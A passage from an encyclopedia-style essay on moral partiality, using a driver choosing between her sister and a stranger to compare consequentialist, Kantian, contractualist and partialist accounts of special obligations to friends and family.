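| Her sister well, the stranger hardly at all | 95% × 10 = 9.5 | 60% × 11 = 6.6 | Sister |
| Both patients well | 95% × 10 = 9.5 | 95% × 11 = 10.45 | Stranger |
| Neither patient well | 30% × 10 = 3 | 30% × 11 = 3.3 | Stranger |

In the first row, taking her sister is the better choice on a completely impartial calculation. In the second, she has learned as much about the stranger as about her sister, and taking the stranger is better. If her chance of success with her sister stays at 95 per cent, taking the stranger becomes the better choice once her chance of success with the stranger passes about 86 per cent.

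Jackson's argument depends on uneven ignorance, in which the driver can do much more for her sister than for other people. Ignorance alone doesn't justify partiality, since in the third row someone equally ignorant about both patients should take the stranger too. Learning more will usually reduce the difference in how much the driver can do for each, because she already knows her sister well and has more to learn about the stranger.

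In some cases, aid charities already make up for a donor's lack of knowledge about strangers. A donor does not need to know anything about a child with malaria if the charity knows which medicine the child needs and can deliver it. Jackson's argument therefore supports spending an evening with a troubled friend more strongly than it supports spending money on a friend who already has plenty.

Jackson's argument also gives more weight to familiarity than to kinship. If the driver were a nurse who had treated the stranger for ten years and had not seen her sister since childhood, the argument would favour the stranger even more strongly. Many people would still think the family tie counted for something.

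In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Michael Smith describes a case to which this argument does not apply. A man called Bloggs can give $100 to either his child or a stranger. He believes that the stranger would buy something slightly more beneficial, and that the consequences would otherwise be the same. He cares more about his child than about strangers, and he gives the money to his child. Bloggs has no doubts about the outcome, so the fact that he knows his child better cannot justify the choice. A consequentialist can still defend him as Railton defends Juan, by arguing that a father who would choose otherwise would have a worse character overall.

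### An agent with fewer limits

Many of the arguments so far depend on people being unable to foresee what happens to strangers, trust their own calculations, or work for humanity without getting exhausted. Hare's archangel can do all of these things. It doesn't need a habit of favouring its sister to guard against error, and if the expected benefit were 9.5 from helping her and 10.45 from helping a stranger, it would help the stranger.

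Railton accepts a version of this consequence. He writes that how demanding his morality is for a person depends on how bad the world is, what other people do, what institutions exist, and how much that person can do. Good institutions make it less demanding for everyone. Where a public relief service works well, for example, untrained people who rush to a disaster will probably get in its way, so they should stay at home. Greater personal ability makes it more demanding, because the more a person could do for strangers with little sacrifice, the weaker her case for attending mainly to her friends. This matters for artificial agents too, since their limits may be very different from ours.

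Woodcock gives the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whose limits seem to have been unusual. Nader reportedly had very few close relationships, yet he had worked for the public good for more than 50 years without any sign of burning out. He once publicly attacked a former colleague for agreeing to give carmakers more time to fit air bags, and later defended the attack by saying that friendship mattered less than getting life-saving standards into law. Nader could not use Juan's defence if it were only that people without close relationships burn out.

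Nader may be a rare exception, and even he was helped by other people's partiality. Woodcock notes that Nader grew up in a stable, caring family and acquired his sense of justice there. So the argument about upbringing holds up better than the argument about burnout. However capable adults become, children may still need somebody who is devoted to them in particular. This justifies the devotion of parents and others who bring up children, but it gives much less support to an able adult who favours her equally able friends.

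Friendship might also be worth having for its own sake. Railton denies that only happiness is good in itself, and suggests a list that includes solidarity, knowledge, autonomy and beauty. On a view like this, even an archangel would have a reason to protect close relationships. Suppose that if the well-informed driver abandoned her sister, the damage to their relationship would count as a loss of 2 units. Her calculation would then favour her sister, since the stranger's advantage is only 0.95.

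But adding friendship to the list of goods doesn't give anyone a special reason to protect her own friendships. Brink (2001), in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*, points out that a consequentialist who values friendship has no reason to put her own friend first when she could do as much or more for a stranger's friend. If the driver could use the evening to prevent a worse rupture between two sisters she has never met, the value of sisterhood would count in favour of doing that.

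Thomas Hurka tries to avoid this result in *Value and Friendship* (2006). He suggests that the good and bad things in a person's life have agent-relative value, so that they matter more from her friend's point of view than similar things in a stranger's life. Friendship then consists in appropriate attitudes to those things, and the attitudes matter less than the things themselves. This would explain why it is wrong to betray a friend to bring about more friendships among other people, as Hurka and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon both believe. Hurka's view still requires people to promote what is good, but it gives up the impartial starting point. If the sister's 10 units count as 15 for the driver and as 10 for everyone else, there is no longer a single total that everyone ought to increase.

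Another argument for partiality is that consequentialism is collectively self-defeating, which Smith thinks is the strongest form of the objection about nearest and dearest. If large numbers of people lived to maximize neutral value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. Greater knowledge and skill would not solve this problem, because people who lived only to help each other would have little left to help each other with. But this argument shows only that the world needs many partial people, so one very capable helper could still be impartial while everybody else had favourites.

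### The friend who would leave

Sophisticated consequentialists may be unable to be real friends, even if they can have good reasons to form friendships. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, accept that Railton has removed the general good from Juan's motives, but they think a relationship also depends on the conditions under which each person would end it. Two business partners may like each other, but if each would leave as soon as the business stopped making money, their relationship is not simply a friendship. A sophisticated consequentialist is disposed to leave a friend when a life without that friend would do more good. Cocking and Oakley conclude that this disposition is incompatible with real friendship, however warmly the consequentialist feels towards the friend.

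Railton had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that "contingency is not expendability". Friends who drift apart because one moves away or becomes too predictable may still have been real friends. A man can also love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though he can't have an overriding commitment to each, since the two might conflict. Railton infers that the strength of a commitment to someone is separate from whether it is for her own sake. He adds that Juan's commitment to Linda depends on his moral character, and that people often love each other partly for their characters. A critic would therefore have to show that this particular condition would ruin the marriage.

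Railton is right that a friendship can survive having conditions. Most people would drop a friend who started torturing animals, and nobody thinks less of their friendships for it. But that condition concerns the friend, whereas a consequentialist's condition can fail when neither friend has changed, because a famine has begun on another continent or a vaccine has become cheaper. A woman who learned that her best friend would leave her over the price of a vaccine could reasonably feel less secure than one whose friend would leave her only for cruelty. Railton grants, in discussing people who pursue their own happiness, that it probably matters what a commitment is contingent on.

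Elinor Mason gave consequentialists a stronger reply, which Woodcock discusses. Mason thinks a consequentialist should have a settled disposition to be a loyal friend. If she were disposed to leave a friendship whenever that was best, her friends would distrust her, which would destroy what was valuable in the friendships. A consequentialist with the loyal disposition never asks whether a particular friendship is worth keeping, and she would give up the whole disposition only in extreme circumstances. Mason's example is Sam, who catches a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar, and who should therefore stop having friends.

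This makes consequentialists loyal, perhaps too loyal. Robert Card objects that someone whose friend was drawing him into crime and drug use could end that friendship only by deciding to give up friendship altogether. Woodcock adds the case of a friend in financial trouble who asks for help embezzling money from innocent investors. Anyone ought to refuse, even if that ends the friendship, and can do so without giving up friendship in general.

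Woodcock himself thinks a sophisticated consequentialist must examine her friendships often enough to avoid indefensible acts of loyalty, but seldom enough to remain a committed friend. He admits that it is hard to know how often that is, but considers this a practical difficulty rather than a defect in the theory. He argues that consequentialists already have to make rough estimates about many other things and can do the same here.

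That seems a reasonable policy for human beings, who become distant when they keep asking whether a friendship is worth keeping. It would suit an archangel less well, because an archangel could keep checking every alternative without becoming less attentive. It would have little reason to stop checking, so it would come closest to the friend whom Cocking and Oakley describe. It could still bind itself in advance to stay if its friends could tell it had done so and their trust was valuable enough, but it would decide whether to do that by calculation too.

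### Partiality and equal respect

Kant thought that people have a duty to make the happiness of others one of their aims, rather than a duty to increase total happiness. He called this duty imperfect, which means that it leaves them some freedom to decide whom to help, how and how much. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that a person can wish everyone equally well while doing much more for those closer to them, without violating the universality of the principle they act on. On a Kantian view, the stranger in the hospital case has a right that the driver not deceive him or push him out of her way, and she may not be indifferent to people like him in general. But he has no right to this particular lift, so she can drive her sister and still respect him as an equal.

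Marcia Baron developed this kind of defence in "Impartiality and Friendship" (1991). She argued that critics of impartial moralities tend to confuse first-order with second-order impartiality, and so assume that impartial principles would require people to act impartially all the time.

Barbara Herman explained how a sense of duty can govern conduct without driving out affection. In "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981), she imagined a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and immediately wants to help. A helper moved by sympathy alone might not consider that the other person may be stealing a painting. In Herman's account, duty can work as a background limit, so that someone acts out of sympathy or love, but only if the act is permissible.

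Like Juan, Herman's agent acts from love under a moral condition. But Juan must be ready to change his life whenever another life would do more good, while she must hold back only when helping would be wrong. She would refuse to help a friend embezzle money, but she would not leave a friend because a vaccine had become cheaper. Most people expect their friends to have limits of this kind, so Cocking and Oakley's objection has much less force against her. Williams would still complain that a man who checks whether he may save his wife has "one thought too many", though this is a complaint about the man's character.

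Contractualists base a similar permission on agreement. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it would place on her with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. Brian Barry defended a related view of justice in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that consequentialists extend to "the whole of conduct" a standard that common sense applies only to judges and bureaucrats at work. Barry instead applied impartiality to the choice of rules that everyone could accept, and those rules can leave people free to care more about some people than others.

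Suppose that everyone had to choose between two rules for the hospital drive. One lets people take their relatives when the gains are nearly equal, and the other always requires them to take whoever would gain more. The stranger would do slightly better under the stricter rule this evening, but on other evenings he too would have to leave his own sister at the roadside, and his family could never count on him. He therefore has only a weak reason to reject the permissive rule, while the driver has a much stronger reason to reject the strict one. If the stranger would die without the lift and the driver's relative would merely have a sore ankle for a day, his reason would be much stronger than hers, and the driver would no longer be permitted to favour her.

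The permissive rule is harder to justify to someone who has no relatives or friends with cars. He loses whenever other people favour their own, and he has nobody to favour him. A contractualist has to take this complaint seriously, and the natural answer is to pair the permission with a public ambulance service that everyone helps to pay for. Whether people may reasonably favour their families can therefore depend on what public help they provide for strangers.

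Hooker's rule consequentialism appeals to results, as Mill and Railton do, but uses them to judge rules. The right act is the one that conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the theory with non-consequentialist ones when it discusses impartiality, because the theory gives people different aims. Each person has to follow the rules herself, even if breaking one would lead other people to break fewer. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker considers the drawbacks of getting people to accept a code as well as its benefits. Teaching nearly everyone to care equally about all human beings would take extraordinary effort and resources, and might destroy many of the affections people live for. So the best code leaves considerable room for partiality.

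Railton rejects rule consequentialism because following an excellent set of rules could have devastating results if other people didn't follow it too. He compares its defenders to someone who wants justice done even if the heavens fall. Hooker's code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, and this rule overrides the others when enough is at stake. It handles the most alarming cases, but people still have to decide how bad something must be to count as a disaster.

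These arguments depend less on human limitations, as the case of the driver who can help both patients equally well shows. For the Kantian, her permission to favour her sister never rested on ignorance, so learning about the stranger doesn't remove it. For the contractualist, she still has a sister she loves and a life of her own, and a rule of strict impartiality would still burden both. An agent with no relationships or projects to lose would have a much weaker complaint against that rule, however ignorant or incompetent it was.

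Under rule consequentialism, the right rules depend more on people's abilities, but mostly on those of whole populations. One brilliant driver would still have to follow the rules that suit ordinary people. If almost everyone could judge strangers' needs perfectly, and could easily learn to care about everyone equally without losing much, the best rules might leave far less room for favouring one's own.

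### Whether loyalty is good or only allowed

So far, the Kantian argument shows that the driver may take her sister, but not that she must. Someone who regularly gave her free time to strangers and never to her friends would be using her latitude unusually, but nothing yet shows that she would be acting wrongly.

Brink explains why that falls short of what most people believe about loyalty. He distinguishes constraints that everyone owes to everyone, such as the ban on murder, from personal options, such as the freedom to pursue one's own projects. People have associative duties because of relationships they share. These duties depend on who is related to whom, as options often do, but they bind people as constraints do. Brink thinks that consequentialists have fairly plausible answers about ordinary constraints and options, but that associative duties are harder for them to explain. If the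 driver owes her sister the lift, they have to show that she must give it, not just that she may.

Theories based on equal respect can supply some of these duties. Children need particular people to feed them, and a duty that fell on everyone would leave many of them hungry, so no one could reasonably reject a rule that makes parents responsible for their own children. Kant thought that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without asking them. Friends also encourage each other to rely on them, and someone who has done this for years cannot fairly stop helping without notice. Hooker's rule about friends and family also requires favouring them rather than merely permitting it, so if 10 and 11 are close enough, the driver ought to take her sister.

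So an impartial theory can make loyalty a duty, but it may not account for everything good about loyalty. Railton illustrates the difficulty with another example. Lisa has recovered from a long depression with the help of her oldest friend, Helen, and wants to thank her. Helen replies that Lisa deserved it, that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her, and that she will probably ask Lisa for the same some day. Helen is thinking only about what friends owe each other, not calculating overall benefit, but Railton suggests that Lisa might find her answer distant, even chilling.

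A follower of Herman could say that Helen relied too directly on her sense of duty. She should have acted from affection and kept duty in the background as a check against wrongdoing. That would make her a better friend, and Kantian and contractualist ethics both allow it. But then affection supplies most of the motivation, and the impartial principle is used only to confirm that acting on it isn't wrong. A fundamental impartialist can add that affection is part of a good human life, while insisting that it deserves other people's moral approval because of the rules. Partialists think that Helen had a moral reason to help Lisa because they were friends, before either of them consulted a rule.

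## Special obligations as moral reasons in their own right

Partialists think the driver wrongs her sister if she leaves her behind for the stranger, even though taking the stranger produces 11 units of benefit instead of 10. In their view, being someone's sister is a moral reason by itself, and the driver has to weigh it against the good she could do elsewhere. This reason can be outweighed. If the stranger would die without the lift and the sister could safely wait until morning, almost any partialist would want the stranger to have it. A person who gives the relationship no weight may do a great deal of good, but she will wrong the people close to her whenever the extra good is too small to justify letting them down.

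The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates this kind of reason with the example of Peter, who could buy his friend Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment is an agent-neutral reason to buy it, so Paul, who is not her friend, has that reason too. On the partialist view, Peter's friendship with Mary also gives him an agent-relative reason, which Paul lacks however rich he is.

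A duty can fall on one person without being special in this sense. If you are in a bar and see someone poison the drink of the person next to you, you have to warn her, but anyone else who had seen it would have the same duty. Jackson defends favouritism by treating the driver's sister rather like the person in the bar, as someone the driver happens to be well placed to help. Partialists think the sister would still have a claim on the driver even if other people were better placed to help her.

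The main argument for this view appeals to how people think when they help their friends. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend usually does it because she is his friend, not because he once made an implicit promise or because the world will be better for it. Partialists take such motives as evidence that the obligation rests on the friendship itself. Impartialists reply that a motive need not be a justification. Most people drive on the correct side of the road out of habit, but the reason to do it is safety. Lange thinks the debate has reached an impasse, although most philosophers who write about special obligations now seem to side with the partialists.

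Partialists still have to explain why relationships matter. Without an explanation, the reason "because she is my sister" is open to Godwin's question about the magic in the pronoun "my". Partialists have looked for one in the driver's own life, in the relationship, and in the sister herself.

### Projects that give a life its point

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his family needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would probably tell George to take it. Williams objected mainly to the reasoning behind this answer, which treats the convictions George has built his life on as one more preference to be added up with everyone else's.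 He thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments he most deeply identifies with.

Williams later extended this to personal attachments. Some of a person's projects and attachments, which he called ground projects, give her a reason to go on living. If she abandoned one because morality required it, she might have no reason left to do anything, including act morally. He therefore thought that morality cannot reasonably require her to abandon it.

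A ground project has to run through a large part of the person's life, so a passing wish is not enough. The project does not have to be a plan with a goal.

If the driver's life with her sister is a project of this kind, she has a reason to take her sister to hospital that she doesn't have for the stranger. But Williams's argument may not apply to so small a choice. A person whose sister died in a fire might well feel that she had nothing to live for, but few would feel this because a sister had missed 10 units of benefit. The argument also seems to show only that the driver may favour her sister, not that she must. As Lange points out, someone whose project is playing the drums may play instead of doing something more useful, but he does nothing wrong if he gives up drumming.

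Sarah Stroud has suggested that friendships are joint projects, which can create duties between the people who share them. Two friends who have spent five years restoring a boat together have made plans around each other, so one of them can't simply sell her half and leave. This account works well for friends but is less help in explaining what a father owes his baby daughter if he loses interest in her. The baby never joined him in a project, and caring for her is no longer a project of his. He still owes her as much as before, and people would blame him for losing interest.

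Ground projects do not explain even a devoted father's obligations well. He should feed his daughter because she is hungry, and her central place in his life seems the wrong sort of reason. Because of this and similar objections, few philosophers now defend ground projects as the source of special obligations, though some still use them to explain why partiality is permitted.

### The value of a relationship

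Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler look instead to the relationship. Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that personal relationships have final value, meaning that they are valuable for their own sake and not just for what they lead to. Scheffler's argument, from "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), has two premises:

1. People have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake.
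2. Valuing a relationship in this way partly consists in seeing it as a source of reasons, and so of special obligations.
3. Therefore people have good reason to see themselves as having special obligations.

The second premise is plausible. If a man said he treasured his friendship with Tom, but thought Tom's illness gave him no more reason to visit than anyone else's would, we would doubt that he treasured it. But the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people can have good reason to hold a false belief, as a goalkeeper may when seeing himself as unbeatable helps him play. Scheffler therefore needs the reasons for valuing a relationship to show that it is valuable, not just that valuing it is good for people.

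On this account, the driver has reason to value her relationship with her sister, so her sister has a claim to her help that the stranger does not. One extra unit would probably not outweigh that claim. If the sister had tormented her since childhood, there might be nothing in the relationship to value, and the obligation could disappear. The account can also explain why a slave owes his master no loyalty, since their relationship has no value of the relevant kind. It deals better with the father who took up sailing, because he has reason to value his relationship with his daughter whether or not he actually values it.

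The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different counterexample to Scheffler. In it, your neighbours start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. The group is pleasant and worthwhile, and both you and the others would benefit if you went. So you seem to have reason to value being a member, but you have no obligation to go. Scheffler could answer that you don't acquire a relationship with people just because they put you on a list. That seems right, but then he needs to say what a relationship is, and much of his theory will depend on the answer.

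Simon Keller and others object that relationships are the wrong thing to care about. Suppose your friend and a stranger are both drowning, and you save your friend. If your reason was the value of the friendship, you apparently saved her so that the friendship would not end, which is an odd and rather self-absorbed reason to save someone. Kolodny reasonably replies that valuing a friendship partly consists in caring about the friend. You can think only of your friend during the rescue, and the friendship can still explain why you are right to think of her first.

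Diane Jeske also thinks that special obligations come from relationships. According to *Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review of her 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that "reasons of intimacy" are foundational, meaning that they don't derive from anything else, and that people know of them by direct intuition. She therefore doesn't have to explain how a relationship's value creates an obligation, but she has little to say to someone who doesn't share the intuition.

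Jeske has since defended the relationship account against Keller and another critic, Errol Lord. But Jeske (2024) limits how far people may favour their own. She argues in *The scope and limits of partiality* that we have fundamental reasons to care both for our intimates and for anybody in need, so the reasons of intimacy don't by themselves justify the way people actually behave. In the hospital drive, the driver has a reason to help each patient because each is ill, and one more reason to help her sister. She still has to judge whether the extra reason is strong enough. It probably is when the gap is one unit. It is harder to justify a man buying his comfortable brother a better watch while strangers go hungry.

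### The sister herself

In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) gives his own answer to the drowning case, arguing that we need to understand how people come to matter in their own right. On his view, the reasons for treating someone specially are facts about her, such as her worth as a person or the trouble she is in. The relationship is what he calls an enabler, a term he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. An enabler is not itself a reason, but it has to be present for something else to be one. For example, if I promised to meet you, the promise gives me a reason to go only if you didn't force me to make it, but the absence of force isn't an additional reason to go.

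So the driver's reason to take her sister is that her sister is ill and would gain 10 units of benefit. Their being sisters allows this to count for the driver in a way it doesn't for other people. This matches what most people would be thinking about at the wheel, which is the person in pain and not sisterhood.

The stranger is a harder case for the account. He is worth as much as the sister and is just as ill. If somebody's need gives the driver a reason only when she has a relationship with him, she would have no reason to drive the stranger even if he were the only patient and her car were empty, which is plainly false. But if his need counts without a relationship, the facts about the two patients seem to favour him by 11 to 10, and Keller has to explain what else favours the sister.

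Several philosophers have suggested that relationships strengthen the reasons that everyone's needs provide. On this view, both patients give the driver the same kind of reason, but her sister's is stronger. As on Hurka's view, the sister's 10 units count for more for the driver than for other people, and any multiplier above 1.1 puts the sister ahead of the stranger. Someone can therefore think that two people matter equally and that she ought to help one of them first.

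Defenders of the intensifier view have to explain why a relationship should strengthen a reason, and so far they have given different answers. Another problem is that friends owe each other some things that we don't owe to everyone, even to a lesser degree. You should be loyal to your friends, but you have no general reason to be slightly loyal to every stranger, so there is no existing reason for friendship to strengthen. The view therefore fits the hospital drive, in which both patients need the same thing, better than a case in which someone asks a friend to stand by her when people are spreading rumours. In that case it is more natural to say that the friendship itself gives the reason.

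### Ties that nobody chose

The voluntarist objection is that a person can acquire special obligations only through her own voluntary acts. Scheffler, who set it out without endorsing it, describes it as an objection on behalf of the person who would be bound. Promises pass this test because people decide to make them. Family ties seem to fail it, and they can be far more demanding than a promise. A woman may have to rearrange her whole life to look after an ageing father, although she never agreed to be his daughter.

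One reply is that people do agree, but tacitly. John Locke argued, for example, that anyone who enjoys possessions in a country tacitly consents to its government. A. John Simmons has pointed out that silence or inaction counts as consent only under strict conditions. The person has to know that the situation calls for consent, it must be clear how and when she can refuse, and refusing must not have ruinous consequences for her. None of these conditions is met when a two-year-old gets a baby sister.

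A more promising reply is that people can commit themselves gradually. Two sisters may call each other every week for twenty years, lend each other money and look after each other's children. No single call commits either of them, but over time each has repeatedly chosen to be someone the other relies on. The driver in the example has very likely done something similar. This reply satisfies the voluntarist and covers most friendships, but it leaves out a brother who has never done any of these things, and voluntarists will say that he owes his sister nothing special.

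Partialists can also reject the voluntarist's premise that duties must be chosen. Nobody chooses the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and hardly anyone thinks that all moral duties have to be chosen. A voluntarist can answer that we owe people rescue because they are people, and that any further obligation needs a further source. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the source must be a choice.

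If roles can bind people who did not choose them, we need to know which roles do. A concentration camp commandant's superiors expected him to carry out the duties of his position, but he had no moral obligation to do so. Michael Hardimon suggested that an unchosen role binds us if we would accept it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the imagined acceptance then doesn't explain the obligation, because what matters is whether the role is a good one. Michael Sandel argued that some roles partly make us who we are. This is true if it means only that our families and countries shape us, but being shaped by a sexist culture doesn't oblige a woman to obey men. The claim is much harder to believe if it means that she could not have been the same person with another upbringing.

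In "Four Theories of Filial Duty" (2006), Keller offered a more specific reason for children to help their parents. He argued that parents and children can give each other goods that neither can get from anyone else, and rejected the ideas that children are repaying a debt, expressing gratitude or acting as friends. For example, a hired nurse can't take the place of the son an old man brought up. If being the only person who can provide something important gives one a reason to provide it, it matters less whether one chose to be that person. A consequentialist could accept most of this, since it appeals to benefits, so Keller adds that the relationship makes the reason stronger than the benefits alone would.

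The voluntarist objection is most convincing when a relationship is demanding and has never had much value, as when a parent who abandoned a child returns forty years later asking for a home. Defenders of the relationship account can agree that the child owes the parent little, but they would say this is because the relationship had so little value, not because she did not choose it.

### The person left out

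Scheffler's distributive objection is made on behalf of outsiders. In Lange's version, a society has three members, A, B and C, who owe each other only what everyone owes to everyone. Then A and B become close. Their friendship makes both of their lives better, and it also gives them special obligations to each other. C has done nothing, but she is now worse off in three ways:

- A and B used to do her favours that they didn't owe her, and now they mostly do favours for each other.
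- When A cannot meet her ordinary duties to both B and C, it is always C who goes without.
- Sometimes what A owes B as a friend overrides what she owes C as a fellow human being.

So people who already benefit from having a friend receive a second benefit, and C, who has no friend, bears part of the burden. This seems even harder to justify if C is also poorer or more seriously ill than the others.

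The usual reply is that A's friendship with B doesn't reduce what she owes C, but only adds to what she owes B. She still may not steal from C, and she must still pull her out of a river. This accounts for the favours A does for B, since C never had a right to them, but it doesn't account for cases where helping B means not helping C. Suppose that A has one seat in her car, and that B would gain 10 from a lift to hospital and C would gain 11. Before the friendship, C would have had the better claim to the seat, but now B does. A's duty to help C may be the same as before when described by itself, but C no longer gets the lift.

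Partialists can also point out that friendship requires B to make sacrifices for A in return. This reduces the unfairness, but probably doesn't remove it. Most friendships benefit people more than they burden them, or fewer people would want them.

A better answer is that C has no right to insist that A and B remain strangers. If they needed permission from her and every other outsider to become close, nobody could have friends. C is also free to make friends of her own, and most people are insiders in some relationships and outsiders in many others. This does not help someone who is isolated by illness, or whose friends are all as poor as she is. The defence of special obligations therefore works best where even people without friends can get urgent help. Contractualists had to say much the same about permissions to favour one's own.

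The distributive objection shows that A's obligation to B puts somebody else at a disadvantage. That is a good reason not to make such obligations too strong, but it doesn't show that A acts wrongly when she drives B.

### Why race is different

A white man could drive a white patient to hospital instead of a black patient who would gain slightly more, and explain that he was looking after his own. A woman who drives her sister instead of a stranger might give the same explanation. Partialists need a principled basis for accepting her reason and rejecting his. They cannot rely on the claim that racism is hateful, because this man may wish everybody well.

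The projects account handles immoral projects badly. A white supremacist may have built his life around his movement and not know what to live for without it. Williams's defenders can add that a ground project must be morally decent, but then the verdict in this case depends on the moral standard rather than on how much the project matters to the man.

Ronald Dworkin's theory of communities has a similar weakness. He held that members of a group have obligations to one another, even if they didn't choose them, when four conditions are met. Members must believe that the obligations are special to the group, that they are owed personally to each member, that they come from a general concern for each other's well-being, and that the group's practices show equal concern for all members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a white supremacist organization could meet all four,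 because Dworkin requires equal concern only for people inside the group.

David Miller added two conditions, that the relationship must be intrinsically valuable and must not inherently involve injustice. These easily exclude the organization, but the friendly man with the car is a harder case because he belongs to no organization and has no unjust aims. Miller would have to say that merely sharing a race isn't a valuable relationship, which is surely correct but is the claim that needed explaining. Keller likewise leaves unexplained why sisterhood, but not whiteness, enables a special reason.

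Kolodny tried to fill this gap in "Which Relationships Justify Partiality?" (2010). He began with single encounters. If someone helps you once, you have reason to be grateful, and if you injure someone once, you have reason to make amends. A friendship is a long history of encounters, and Kolodny thought it gives you reasons that resemble those from single encounters but reflect the importance of the whole history. He treated shared situations similarly. If something in your own life calls for a certain response, having shared it with another person can give you a reason for special concern for her.

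Two white strangers have no history of encounters, and being white is not a situation that calls for any such response. The sisters have shared a childhood and thousands of meals. Kolodny's proposal also seems to leave room for solidarity among people who have suffered the same persecution, because they share an experience and not just an ancestry. It can even cover pets, because people have a history with them. This fits Jeske's view that people have valuable intimate relationships with other animals.

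This is the best of these answers, though it makes some family ties harder to explain. Suppose the driver learned from a DNA test last week that the other patient was her half-sister, whom she has never met. They share no history, so Kolodny's idea about encounters gives her little reason to favour this sister over the stranger. Some people will think that is correct. Those who feel that close ancestry matters have to explain why it does when the more distant ancestry that members of a race are supposed to share does not.

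### How much a special obligation weighs

Lange describes several ways special obligations are stronger than what we owe to everybody. They can require greater sacrifices, so a parent may have to risk her life in a river to save her own child but not a stranger's. They also often take priority when you can help only one of two people. In Lange's example, your sister and a stranger both need help, and you may be required to help your sister even if her need is less urgent.

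By that standard, 10 against 11 is an easy case. The obligation outweighs so small a difference and would outweigh a somewhat larger one, but partialists have no formula for how much larger. W. D. Ross, who defended a list of separate duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that each duty has some weight and that people have to judge which is weightiest in the circumstances. Impartialists regard this as a weakness, because an act consequentialist can at least say what would settle the matter. This is a real but modest disadvantage, since people also have no formula for weighing honesty against kindness, and few conclude from this that one of them isn't a real moral consideration.

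Special obligations can also affect what one may do to other people. Most moral rules have a threshold, the point at which enough is at stake to justify breaking them. Lange notes that the threshold may be lower when the person who benefits is close to us, so that a parent might be allowed to cause a harm to get badly needed help for her child, but not to get it for a stranger. The threshold may be higher when the person harmed is close to us. Löschke (2025) argues in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds* that friendship can make a normally forbidden act permissible, or even required, in this way. Suppose a friend was unfaithful once and bitterly regrets it, and you could save his otherwise happy marriage by lying to his wife. Some people think you may lie for him, though you could not for a stranger. Others will object that his wife also has an interest in the truth and did not choose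 her husband's friends.

Few partialists think that friendship can justify much more than this. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett describe a man named Carl who has killed someone and asks his friend Dave to help hide the body. Philosophers who agree that Dave should refuse still disagree about why. Cocking and Kennett hold that friendship makes real but nonmoral demands on Dave. Alistair Macleod holds that voluntary acts create moral duties only if the acts are morally permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which a dear friend turns out to be a serial killer, and concludes that you have an obligation to protect him but a much stronger reason to turn him in.

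That last answer seems the most convincing. It explains why a good person, and not only a weak one, would find it painful to turn in a friend, and why she might still owe him something afterwards, such as finding him a lawyer or visiting him in prison. In the hospital drive, the driver may leave the stranger behind, but she may not drag him out of a taxi he has already hired so that her sister can have it.

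### Enemies

If people may count their friends' interests for more, perhaps they may count their enemies' interests for less. Philosophers call this negative partiality. Lange's example is giving a stranger one unit of happiness when you could have given an adversary three. In the hospital drive, suppose the patient who would gain 11 is a neighbour who has persecuted the driver for years, and the one who would gain 10 is a stranger.

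Many people would forgive the driver for taking the stranger instead of her neighbour, but that doesn't show that partiality is justified. If the neighbour deserves less help because he is a bully, he deserves less from everyone, and a passing motorist should leave him behind too. Negative partiality requires a more personal reason, one that would allow the driver to discount his interests when the motorist may not.

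Lange and Brandt (2025), in *The Enmity Relationship as Justified Negative Partiality*, argue that enmity can justify partiality against a person, and that enemies may sometimes give less consideration to each other's interests. They find that both the projects account and the relationships account can be extended to enemies, but that doing so highlights problems with each. One possible problem for the projects account is that a man may organize his life around a feud, and if ground projects justify partiality, it is hard to explain why his feud should not. The relationships account derives obligations from the value of friendship, but enmity has no obvious value, so defenders of the account need to find something else in a hostile relationship that could justify treating a person worse.

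Lange (2023), in *Partiality Asymmetries and Morality's Harmonious Propensity*, identifies four asymmetries between positive and negative partiality, and argues that morality tends to preserve good relationships and dissolve hostile ones. On this view, the driver has a reason to end the quarrel with her neighbour even if she may count his interests for less, and giving him the lift might be a way to do it.

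## Whether a person without favourites has a worse character

Some critics could grant that a person without favourites always does the right thing, and still think something is wrong with her. If we swap the figures in the hospital case, so that the sister would gain 11 and the stranger 10, strict impartialists and partialists will then agree that the driver should take her sister. One driver might do so because 11 is more than 10, and another because the passenger is her sister. Both do the same thing with the same results, but most people would rather be the second driver's sister.

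### A visitor who comes out of duty

The best-known example of this kind comes from Stocker's *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008), the French version of an essay he published in 1976. You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith comes all the way across town to see you again. You tell him what a good friend he is, and he protests that he only tries to do his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thinks he ought to, perhaps as a Christian or a communist, or because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and is easier to cheer up, and not because he is your friend.

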